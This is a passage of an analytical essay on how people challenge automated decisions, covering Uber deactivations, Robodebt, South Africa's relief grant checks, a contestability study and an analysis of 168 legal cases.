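Article 22 concerns how a company makes a decision, so the authority didn't have to decide whether any particular driver had cheated or deserved his ratings. A driver whom the software correctly identified as a fraudster had the same right to human involvement as Daniel. If the fine survives the appeal, it is strong evidence that drivers lacked a proper procedure, but it can't be used to tell how many of them should have kept their accounts.

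The fine also does not restore anyone's account or lost earnings. Fines go to the Dutch state, whereas Uber owed the daily penalties in the court case to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

It is also uncertain whether the fines will be paid. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. Uber is contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024.

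### Newer rights in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

A driver removed today may have other rules to rely on, depending on where he works.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | A work platform restricts, suspends or closes an account | A human decision, written reasons and a review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision uses the output of a high-risk AI system | An explanation |
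| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a way to contest |
| Australian Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | A computer program makes a significant decision or contributes substantially to it | A general description in a privacy policy |

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to what a deactivated driver needs. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so its effect in practice is still unknown.

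Article 86 of the AI Act covers many more people. When Metikoš wrote in 2023, the European Commission's proposal for the Act gave people affected by a decision no right to an explanation. The final text lets them ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, so it could help people like the fourth Uber driver or Aisha. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, evaluate workers or end their contracts. However, Article 86 gives no right to a review, and a simple rule that closes any account below 4.6 stars might not count as AI.

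The start date of the right in Article 86 isn't entirely clear either. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for this right and for most high-risk duties, but National Law Review notes that the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for the systems on this list to 2 December 2027. People probably won't be able to rely on Article 86 before then, because it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. One could still argue that the right already applies, since Article 86 itself is in a different chapter.

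The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, even when a human could decide instead. Under those rules, Uber might have found it easier to argue that automatic deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

The United Kingdom has already moved in this direction by letting companies base automated decisions on their "legitimate interests", which EU law does not allow. The companies must tell people about the decisions and let them obtain a human review. In *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Mills & Reeve doubts that this would have made Uber's process lawful. The British approach relies more on safeguards after the decision, so Daniel could lose a week's income before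 anybody checked the bridge, and they would check it only if he knew to ask.

Australia's new duty gives the least help of the four to someone who wants to dispute a decision. An organisation's privacy policy will have to list the kinds of personal information its programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or substantially support. Daniel could learn from the policy that Uber uses location data to decide on suspensions, about as much as the European drivers could learn from Uber's privacy notice before they went to court.

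The driver would do better under Australian employment law. Since February 2025, people who have worked regularly through a platform for at least six months and earn less than a set limit have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. They generally have 21 days to apply. The Commission can order the platform to reactivate the account and make up lost pay, whether a person or a program closed it.

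## Automated welfare decisions: Robodebt and South Africa's relief grant

Australia's Robodebt scheme required people who had claimed welfare benefits to account for their earnings in each fortnight, sometimes years later. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

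Robodebt applied a fixed rule that anyone could check with a calculator. It did not use machine learning, so its decisions could be explained without the usual obstacle of a model too complex to follow. If a lack of explanation were the main barrier to correcting automated decisions, the scheme's mistakes should have been easy to correct.

### How averaging turned lawful benefits into debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings, but the income figures it used covered a whole financial year and did not show when people received the money. Robodebt divided the annual figure evenly across the year and based the debt on the difference between this average and the income people had reported, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains.

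Suppose that Leah earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Robodebt treats her as having earned the same amount in all 26 fortnights:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

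| Each fortnight from January to June | What happened | What Robodebt assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × 800 = A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, Leah appears to owe A$5,200, although she received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but this doesn't offset the error because she claimed nothing in those months.

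Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging was also unlawful, since the legislation required the department to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. The department had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in the legal magazine LSJ.

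### Proving that a debt does not exist

Before Robodebt, the department's computers flagged mismatches between records, and staff then investigated whether the person had been overpaid. The new system treated every mismatch as an overpayment and sent a letter demanding repayment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*. If someone did not reply, the system automatically passed the case to a debt collector.

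A mismatch is a good reason to review Leah's file but poor evidence that she owes money, judged by Huang and Grote's two standards of evidence. Robodebt treated the mismatch as enough to establish a debt unless she could prove otherwise.

To do that, she would need payslips or bank statements. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old, perhaps from a café that had since closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand these documents itself. It often left getting them to people who had no such power, and it offered them few ways to find out why it had raised a debt.

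Poor explanations were therefore a problem for recipients, but a perfect letter would have solved only part of it. If the department had written, "You earned A$26,000 in the year, so we have assumed A$1,000 a fortnight," Leah would have seen the mistake at once, but she would still have had to find her payslips.

The presumption also hid the scheme's mistakes from the people running it. In the figures, people who had lost their records, or who paid because they assumed the government was right, looked the same as people who really had been overpaid. By 2019, the system had identified an estimated 734,000 overpayments worth A$2 billion. That total counts the system's own conclusions, so it is weak evidence of how many people had received too much.

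### A mistake that critics understood for years

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2017, Whiteford warned about averaging. He recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". Critics had therefore identified the problem well before the government ended the scheme, and a clearer explanation would probably have made little difference.

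The government had a financial reason not to listen to challenges. The Minister for Social Services had proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015. It was meant to recover more than A$1 billion from over 850,000 possible overpayments, and every debt found to be false reduced the savings. Individual challenges could not easily stop the scheme, because a recipient who found her payslips might clear her own debt while the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

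The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

*Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (2021), a case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues in the *European Journal of Information Systems*, treats Robodebt as an organisational failure. It examines how a government programme of this kind begins, keeps going and loses its legitimacy, and describes severe distress among welfare staff as well as citizens. Its focus on organisations helps fill a gap that reviewers of explainability research found.

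The government settled a class action over the debts in late 2020. According to SBS, Holmes considered a further compensation scheme too complex to set up and recommended higher welfare payments instead. That would help people on benefits now, but not someone who had paid a false debt and since found a job.

### Two automatic checks in South Africa

Australia used its automated system to demand money back from people who had already received it, while South Africa uses automated checks to decide who gets its Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant, introduced in May 2020 during the pandemic, pays R370 a month to about 8.5 million adults with little or no income. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) puts the food poverty line at R855 a month. To qualify for the grant, a person must have less than R624 a month.

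The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this every month by comparing applicants' details with bank records and government databases. These checks also use simple rules, according to the court judgment on them.

The bank check adds up the money that entered an applicant's account and compares the total with R624. Suppose Sipho, who has no income, receives R700 from his brother to buy school shoes for his brother's children. SASSA refuses the grant because R700 is more than R624. The bank's record is accurate, but the system wrongly treats the deposit as Sipho's income.

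The database check searches for applicants in the records of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the home affairs department. Someone who left a job a year ago may still be listed as employed. A 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit, which the grant's challengers cited in court, found that the unemployment data were one to two years old. It suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%.

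Five years later, the challengers' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told an appeal court that errors might exclude up to 33% of applicants. The two figures are close but not directly comparable, because many applicants are not eligible, and neither measures how often the current checks are wrong.

In April 2022, the government made applications online-only and gave priority to the bank check where the two checks disagreed. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley, a legal scholar, attributes the fall in successful applicants to the new digital process. That may be partly right, but the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

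A better refusal letter cannot help people who are unable to apply in the first place. Campaigners estimate that online-only applications shut out about 14% of eligible people because they lack internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

### Appeals without new evidence

Applicants have 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. The regulations bar them from submitting evidence they did not provide when they applied. The application form doesn't let people upload extra information, so Sipho could not show the tribunal his brother's message about the shoes. The tribunal would see the same R700, as a second reviewer of Aisha's original file would see the same 46%.

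Brickhill said that people file a million appeals a month and that the tribunal refuses 99% of them, which he called a "massive red flag". As with the platforms' reversal rates, the refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell how many of the original decisions were wrong, and a tribunal that relies on the same records will usually repeat any mistake. If a third of the appealed refusals were wrong, about 330,000 appeals a month should succeed, but only 10,000 do. Some of those 330,000 would be repeat appeals from the same people, because SASSA reassesses applicants every month.

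According to the state's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, SASSA tells unsuccessful applicants why it refused them, and they can then correct the relevant database before the tribunal checks it again. This could help someone whose former employer still lists her as an employee, if the other agency updates its records in time. It would not help Sipho, because his bank record contains no error.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal as an independent adviser to the court, argued that people need individual reasons they can understand and that a bare online rejection does not provide these. "You received R700 on 3 June" would help Sipho more than "Your income is too high", but even with the more specific reason, the regulations would not let him submit the evidence that matters.

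### The High Court ruling and the government's appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) declared that the online-only rule, the two automated checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, which would exclude the R700 for the shoes. He also ordered the government to plan for increases in the grant and the income limit.

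Twala accepted that a system paying out public money needs safeguards against fraud and error, but he concluded that the government was using the grant's safeguards to reduce the number of people who received it. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. In Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice similarly argues that the government added the barriers after the Treasury had decided how much to spend.

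The Treasury denied any improper purpose and argued that a broader appeal process could deal with mistakes. The government conceded that the existing process was too narrow, so both sides agreed that applicants should be able to submit new evidence. Twala considered this inadequate because people without money for food would still have to wait for the appeal. He also called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own databases.

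The ruling does not reopen past refusals, and the government appealed against it. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in Bloemfontein on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, as GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The state replied that it had introduced self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Brickhill said the kiosks were available only at some offices.

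### What the agencies gain from automation

The agencies' strongest argument for automated checks is scale. Van Eeden told the court that about 15 million people were on the grant system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". A rough calculation supports him. If an official spent ten minutes on each person every month and worked 140 hours a month, SASSA would need almost 18,000 officials just for this grant.

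Bank records can also reveal income that an applicant has left off the form. The Treasury argued that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably. Checking bank records would miss people paid in cash, but it would catch many others with unreported income. Each wrongful payment leaves less money for people in need.

But SASSA could let people dispute the results without having an official look at every application. At ten minutes each, a million appeals a month would require about 1,200 officials. That is still expensive, and difficult cases may take longer, but many would be as simple as Sipho's. Accepting more kinds of evidence might also encourage more people to appeal, but correcting an outdated database could prevent the same person from appealing again the next month.

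The Treasury said that the changes the campaigners wanted could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the government raised the grant and the income limit. Those figures don't measure the cost of letting applicants submit a bank statement. The Treasury's estimate of up to R60 billion a year for excluding loans and gifts from income is more relevant to Sipho's case, though Twala found the government's costings highly speculative.

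Australia's department had similar reasons for comparing records automatically. People sometimes under-report their earnings, and staff could not have examined every file. These reasons justify using a computer to select files for staff to examine, but not treating everyone whose file is selected as a debtor.

### What people ask for

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) is a study of what people would need to contest a decision by a public agency. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Nine had properties in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and the others in the United States, Portugal, Germany and Canada. The researchers chose seven people with low knowledge of AI, seven with medium and seven with high. They held the interviews online in July and August 2023,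 and each lasted about an hour.

The scenario came from a system that Amsterdam had designed to help staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate, but had not put into use by January 2024. Participants read a letter, apparently from their own city, saying they had rented out their home illegally. It gave a first warning, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by phone. They then received an information sheet about the system's purpose, data and model, with a feature attribution showing what contributed to the risk score in their case. For example, the street added 3.87 and an entry on whether the report was anonymous added 2.5.

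The researchers identified three needs:

- **Cooperation in making sense of the decision.** Everyone's priority was to know why the system had flagged them, but the attribution did not satisfy them. One participant wanted to know what he had done wrong and said, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants also wanted to discuss the decision with an official who could turn the information into something they could use.
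- **Support in contesting it.** They generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, and some wanted help from other people in the same position.
- **Proper attribution of responsibility.** They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job. Some suggested that staff should check for errors before sending a letter, and a few wanted compensation for the time spent proving their innocence.

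People's knowledge of AI affected what information they could use. Those with low knowledge mostly did not care how the system worked, because they did not see how knowing this would help their case. Only people with experience of fairness in AI felt able to use details of the model and its development. Publishing more technical information would therefore mainly help people who already knew the most about AI.

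The participants were reacting to an imagined letter, and 21 interviews are too few to show how common each need is. They also had homes to rent out, and many had a background in computing, engineering or law. People applying for R370 a month are likely to find it harder to pay for advice or spend an afternoon looking for documents, so they probably need more support.

### Is explanation the main barrier?

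The interviews give some support to the view that it is, since everyone asked for a reason first. But a reason was only part of the first need, and the other two needs concern what happens after a person understands the decision. How much those two matter depends on where an appeal is most likely to fail.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. To get a refusal corrected, a person must understand the mistake, appeal before the deadline, have proof, and reach a reviewer who will act on it. The percentages below are invented, and each applies to the people who got past the previous step.

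| | Understand the mistake | Appeal in time | Have proof | Reviewer acts on the proof | Refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation, new evidence barred | 50% | 60% | 50% | 2% | 3 |
| Full explanation, new evidence barred | 100% | 60% | 50% | 2% | 6 |
| Poor explanation, new evidence accepted | 50% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 135 |
| Full explanation, new evidence accepted | 100% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 270 |

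A full explanation doubles the number of people who get a correction, from three to six when the reviewer can't consider their evidence and from 135 to 270 when the reviewer can. If the agency also obtained the missing records itself, as Australia's department had the power to do, the total would rise to 540.

On this evidence, a lack of explanation was not the main barrier to challenging decisions in either welfare scheme. Robodebt's recipients needed records, while South Africa's applicants needed a tribunal that would look at the records they had. But a lack of explanation may well be the main barrier for someone like Ruth, who could easily disprove the false debt if she knew about it.

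An adviser can notice a mistake, know which document to ask for and meet the deadline. Groups can also challenge a rule that no individual appeal would change. Participants in the rental study thought they could dispute the system itself more easily together, partly because several similar mistakes would reveal a pattern. In South Africa, 79 grant applicants gave sworn statements supporting the case, according to the Institute for Economic Justice. Lawyers from the Socio-Economic Rights Institute represented the two organisations. Twala relied on such statements as uncontradicted evidence that outdated records were excluding eligible people.

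Collective action is slow, however. The case began in July 2023, and the appeal judges heard it more than three years later. An eligible person whom SASSA refused every month from July 2023 to August 2026 would have missed R13,880, made up of nine payments of R350 and 29 of R370.

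## 168 legal cases: what separated successful challenges from failed ones

The South African applicants could show a court what was wrong with the automated checks because researchers and lawyers had collected evidence. In the same preprint that proposes letting people query a model, Stewart examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 to see whether evidence was linked to success more generally.

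Stewart reviewed about 800 results from two legal databases and added cases from US regulators' records, academic surveys, journalists and campaign groups. A case qualified if an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against someone, and if that person or a representative had formally challenged it. Most of the cases are American. Stewart sorted them by how much evidence the challengers obtained:

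- **Full access:** They had the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases.
- **Partial access:** They had outputs, or could infer patterns from aggregate data, but lacked the inputs or the logic.
- **No access:** The system remained opaque throughout.

A challenge counted as successful if it produced a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or injunction for the challengers, or a formal finding by a regulator. A successful challenge could therefore leave the original decision in place. For example, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US regulator's claim that its hiring software had filtered out older applicants, but the payment did not itself give those applicants jobs.

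### Outcomes with and without evidence

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 45 ÷ 51 = 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 56 ÷ 58 = 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 1 ÷ 11 = 9% |
| All cases | 102 | 18 | 48 | 102 ÷ 120 = 85% |

The only challenge that succeeded without evidence was in California in 2021. The state's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits on suspicion of fraud, and it reversed the lockouts after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

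Challenges with full access seem to have succeeded slightly less often than those with partial access, but all six failures with full access were cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Excluding these cases, Stewart reports a 97% success rate for full access in the text, but the table implies 45 out of 45, or 100%, and an appendix lists 45 out of 46.

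The platform cases probably did not involve full access, because the courts dismissed them before the two sides would normally exchange evidence. The Supreme Court also decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under an anti-terrorism law rather than Section 230. Moving all six to the group without access would widen the gap to 45 out of 45 against 1 out of 17, but not because of evidence, since a claim that the law doesn't recognise will fail however much the challenger knows about the algorithm.

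Stewart's figures have other inconsistencies. The text describes challenges to Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the published list of cases codes all three as having no access. Counting the entries in that list gives success rates of 46 out of 52 for full access, 48 out of 49 for partial access and 1 out of 14 for no access. The broad pattern is the same, but one group has only 11 resolved cases, so a few coding decisions can noticeably change its success rate.

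### Explanations and lawyers

Stewart also compared cases by the quality of the explanation. A high-quality explanation named specific factors and gave weights, thresholds or amounts, while a partial one named only general categories.

| Explanation | Success with access to evidence | Success without access |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 (92%) | 1 of 5 |
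| None | 33 of 35 (94%) | 0 of 4 |

The table is weak evidence for Stewart's conclusion that what an organisation tells people matters far less than whether they can verify it, though the conclusion may be true. Nearly everyone with access won, so a better explanation could hardly have raised their success rate. Only four people or groups had a high-quality explanation without access. Even if such challenges succeeded half the time, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance of all four failing.

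The measures of explanation quality and access to evidence also overlap. Stewart's coding guide uses a credit refusal with listed factors as an example of a high-quality explanation, and the factors US lenders must disclose after a refusal as an example of partial access to evidence. If Aisha's bank told her it had refused her because her debt-to-income ratio was 46%, that sentence could count as both an explanation and access to evidence.

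Challengers with more resources had access more often. Government agencies had it in all 34 of their resolved cases, and public interest groups, unions and academics had it in 51 of 55. People with private lawyers or no lawyer had it in 23 of 32. In this last group, 17 of the 23 challenges with access succeeded, compared with one of the nine without, and the six that failed despite access were again the platform cases. Differences in resources therefore don't explain the whole pattern, though these categories don't separate people with skilled private lawyers from people with no lawyer.

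### Five points at which a challenge can fail

Evidence is only one of the things that a challenger needs. Stewart describes five points of failure, which apply to Aisha's mortgage as follows:

| Point of failure | What happens to Aisha | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | The bank refuses her without saying why. | An explanation |
| Reasons without evidence | It blames her debts but won't show her the 46%. | Her data, and a way to check the result |
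| Evidence without a forum | She can prove the figure is wrong, but nobody handles complaints. | Someone who must hear her case |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer can reject her complaint for any reason. | Published criteria for reversing a refusal |
| Standards without remedies | The reviewer accepts that the ratio is 34%, but the refusal stands. | A duty to correct the decision |

In the Australian system that Lyons and colleagues describe, a statement of reasons should include the findings of fact and the evidence behind them, so a person who receives one can begin to check the decision. A body that reviews the merits of the decision can make a new one, but a court that reviews only whether the process was lawful has to send the case back to the original decision maker.

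Real cases don't always fit one row. South Africa's grant applicants had a tribunal, and some had evidence, but the rules didn't allow the tribunal to consider it. Stewart assigns each case a main obstacle, which was access to evidence in 126 of the 168 cases. However, only 28 cases had no access by the end, so at least 98 of the 126 challengers got at least some. Lack of reasons was the main obstacle in only 7% of cases, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because someone who doesn't know why a bank refused her, or that software was involved, is unlikely to sue.

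### Eric Loomis's risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with a similar group. Loomis scored high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

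Loomis could see his scores and 21 recorded answers about his past, including that the police had arrested him 12 times. He could not see how the program weighted these answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. He argued that the secrecy violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016), writing for the state's Supreme Court, rejected this argument. She reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores.

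The ruling did bar judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the way COMPAS weighs its factors is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help a defendant check whether his score is accurate.

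Loomis was better placed than Ruth, whose lender never showed her the false debt, because he could have noticed a wrong number of arrests. But he could not have shown that the program gave too much weight to a correct number. Even showing that might not have shortened his sentence, since the judge claimed he would have given the same one without the scores, which is hard to check.

The law review article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

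Stewart uses Loomis to illustrate a challenge that failed for lack of evidence, and writes that the court called the program's opacity "a significant problem". The phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Abrahamson, who was describing the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS. She thought the court should have accepted a brief from Northpointe. Stewart also codes Loomis as having no access, although the coding guide lists an individual risk score as partial access.

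### The Houston teachers' scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), nine teachers joined their union's lawsuit against the district. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out their claim about unfair procedure, but sided with the district on part of the case. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a successful court challenge by twelve teachers and their union, but the court didn't decide whether the teachers had won. The twelve were union members whom the union's president identified as having lost their contracts because of low scores.

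EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was. A result below −2 earned the lowest rating. Suppose that a teacher's pupils fell 3 points short of the average and the standard error was 1.25:

−3 ÷ 1.25 = −2.4

If one of those points had come from the wrong pupils' results, the correct figure would be −2 ÷ 1.25 = −1.6, and she would move up a category. This could decide whether she kept her job, because in 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by these scores.

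A teacher facing dismissal was entitled to a hearing, where she could question witnesses and present evidence. But the software company SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which didn't verify the scores itself. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores, and the teachers' expert failed to do so even with much greater access to the code. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake in a score, so finding one might not have been enough.

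The court applied an established rule that a school district must explain a teacher's dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any errors in it. It found ample support for the claim that the district had not done this.

The two sides settled later that year. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs. The lawsuit had not asked for damages, and the terms the union describes protect teachers from future dismissals but do not reverse past ones.

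Both Loomis and the teachers complained that a trade secret kept them from checking their scores. The Houston court cited the Loomis ruling and noted that the score in that case had not determined the sentence. In Houston, a low score could be the stated reason for a dismissal. Loomis could also inspect some of the information behind his score, while the teachers could verify very little. Both could make the constitutional argument because they were challenging public bodies, but Aisha could not use it against a private bank.

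Stewart's list does not include the Houston case, which would be hard to classify. The settlement was large enough to count as a success, but the teachers were never able to verify their scores. Their strongest claim was based on their lack of evidence.

### Why the success rates can mislead

Strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Lawyers prefer to take them, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure. Suppose that 50 people have strong cases and 50 have weak ones. Strong cases succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 10%, whether or not the person sees any evidence. If 45 of the strong cases and only five of the weak ones obtain access, the results are:

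| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 45 | 5 | 40.5 + 0.5 = 41 | 82% |
| No access | 5 | 45 | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 | 18% |

Access makes no difference to anyone in this example, but it appears to more than quadruple the chance of success.

Stewart acknowledges this problem, but the coding makes it worse. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, and no access if their claims remained general. People with specific claims are more likely to win whatever their access, so the access measure partly reflects the strength of the case.

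The search also favoured successes. Stewart collected formal findings, consent decrees (court-enforceable settlements) and settlements above $50,000 from regulators' records, so investigations that regulators dropped would not appear. Regulators can often demand a company's records, so many of these successes would also count as cases with access.

The cases are not all independent. Four entries, all counted as successes, concern related Amsterdam litigation against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some entries hardly involve a decision about a person, such as a US regulator's action against DoNotPay, a company that falsely advertised a "robot lawyer".

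Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same judgment about access in 47. The coding was reasonably consistent, but a second coder might have disagreed with Stewart both times, as the treatment of Loomis suggests.

The 48 unresolved cases could change the success rates considerably. If every unresolved case with access failed and every one without access succeeded, the rates would be 72% (101 of 140) with access and 64% (18 of 28) without. Even in this very unlikely scenario, the gap would not reverse.

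The $50,000 threshold leaves out smaller victories. If Leah had persuaded the Australian government to settle her false debt of A$5,200, her case would have counted as neither a success nor a failure. People who correct a mistake with a phone call or an internal appeal don't appear in the data, and they may well outnumber those who go to court.

The study supports a more limited conclusion than the contrast between 9% and 97% suggests. Among the challenges that Stewart found, people who obtained no evidence almost never won, so when a challenge fails, it makes sense to check whether a lack of evidence was the reason. The figures don't show how many of the people who lost would have won with access to evidence, or whether explanations help people who never go to court.

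Stewart argues for a right to evidence mainly on grounds of fairness, and the argument doesn't depend on access making challenges more likely to succeed. A challenge should fail only when the evidence doesn't support it, and nobody can know whether it does if the challenger can't examine the evidence. This seems right, and it would apply even if most people who checked their scores found nothing wrong.
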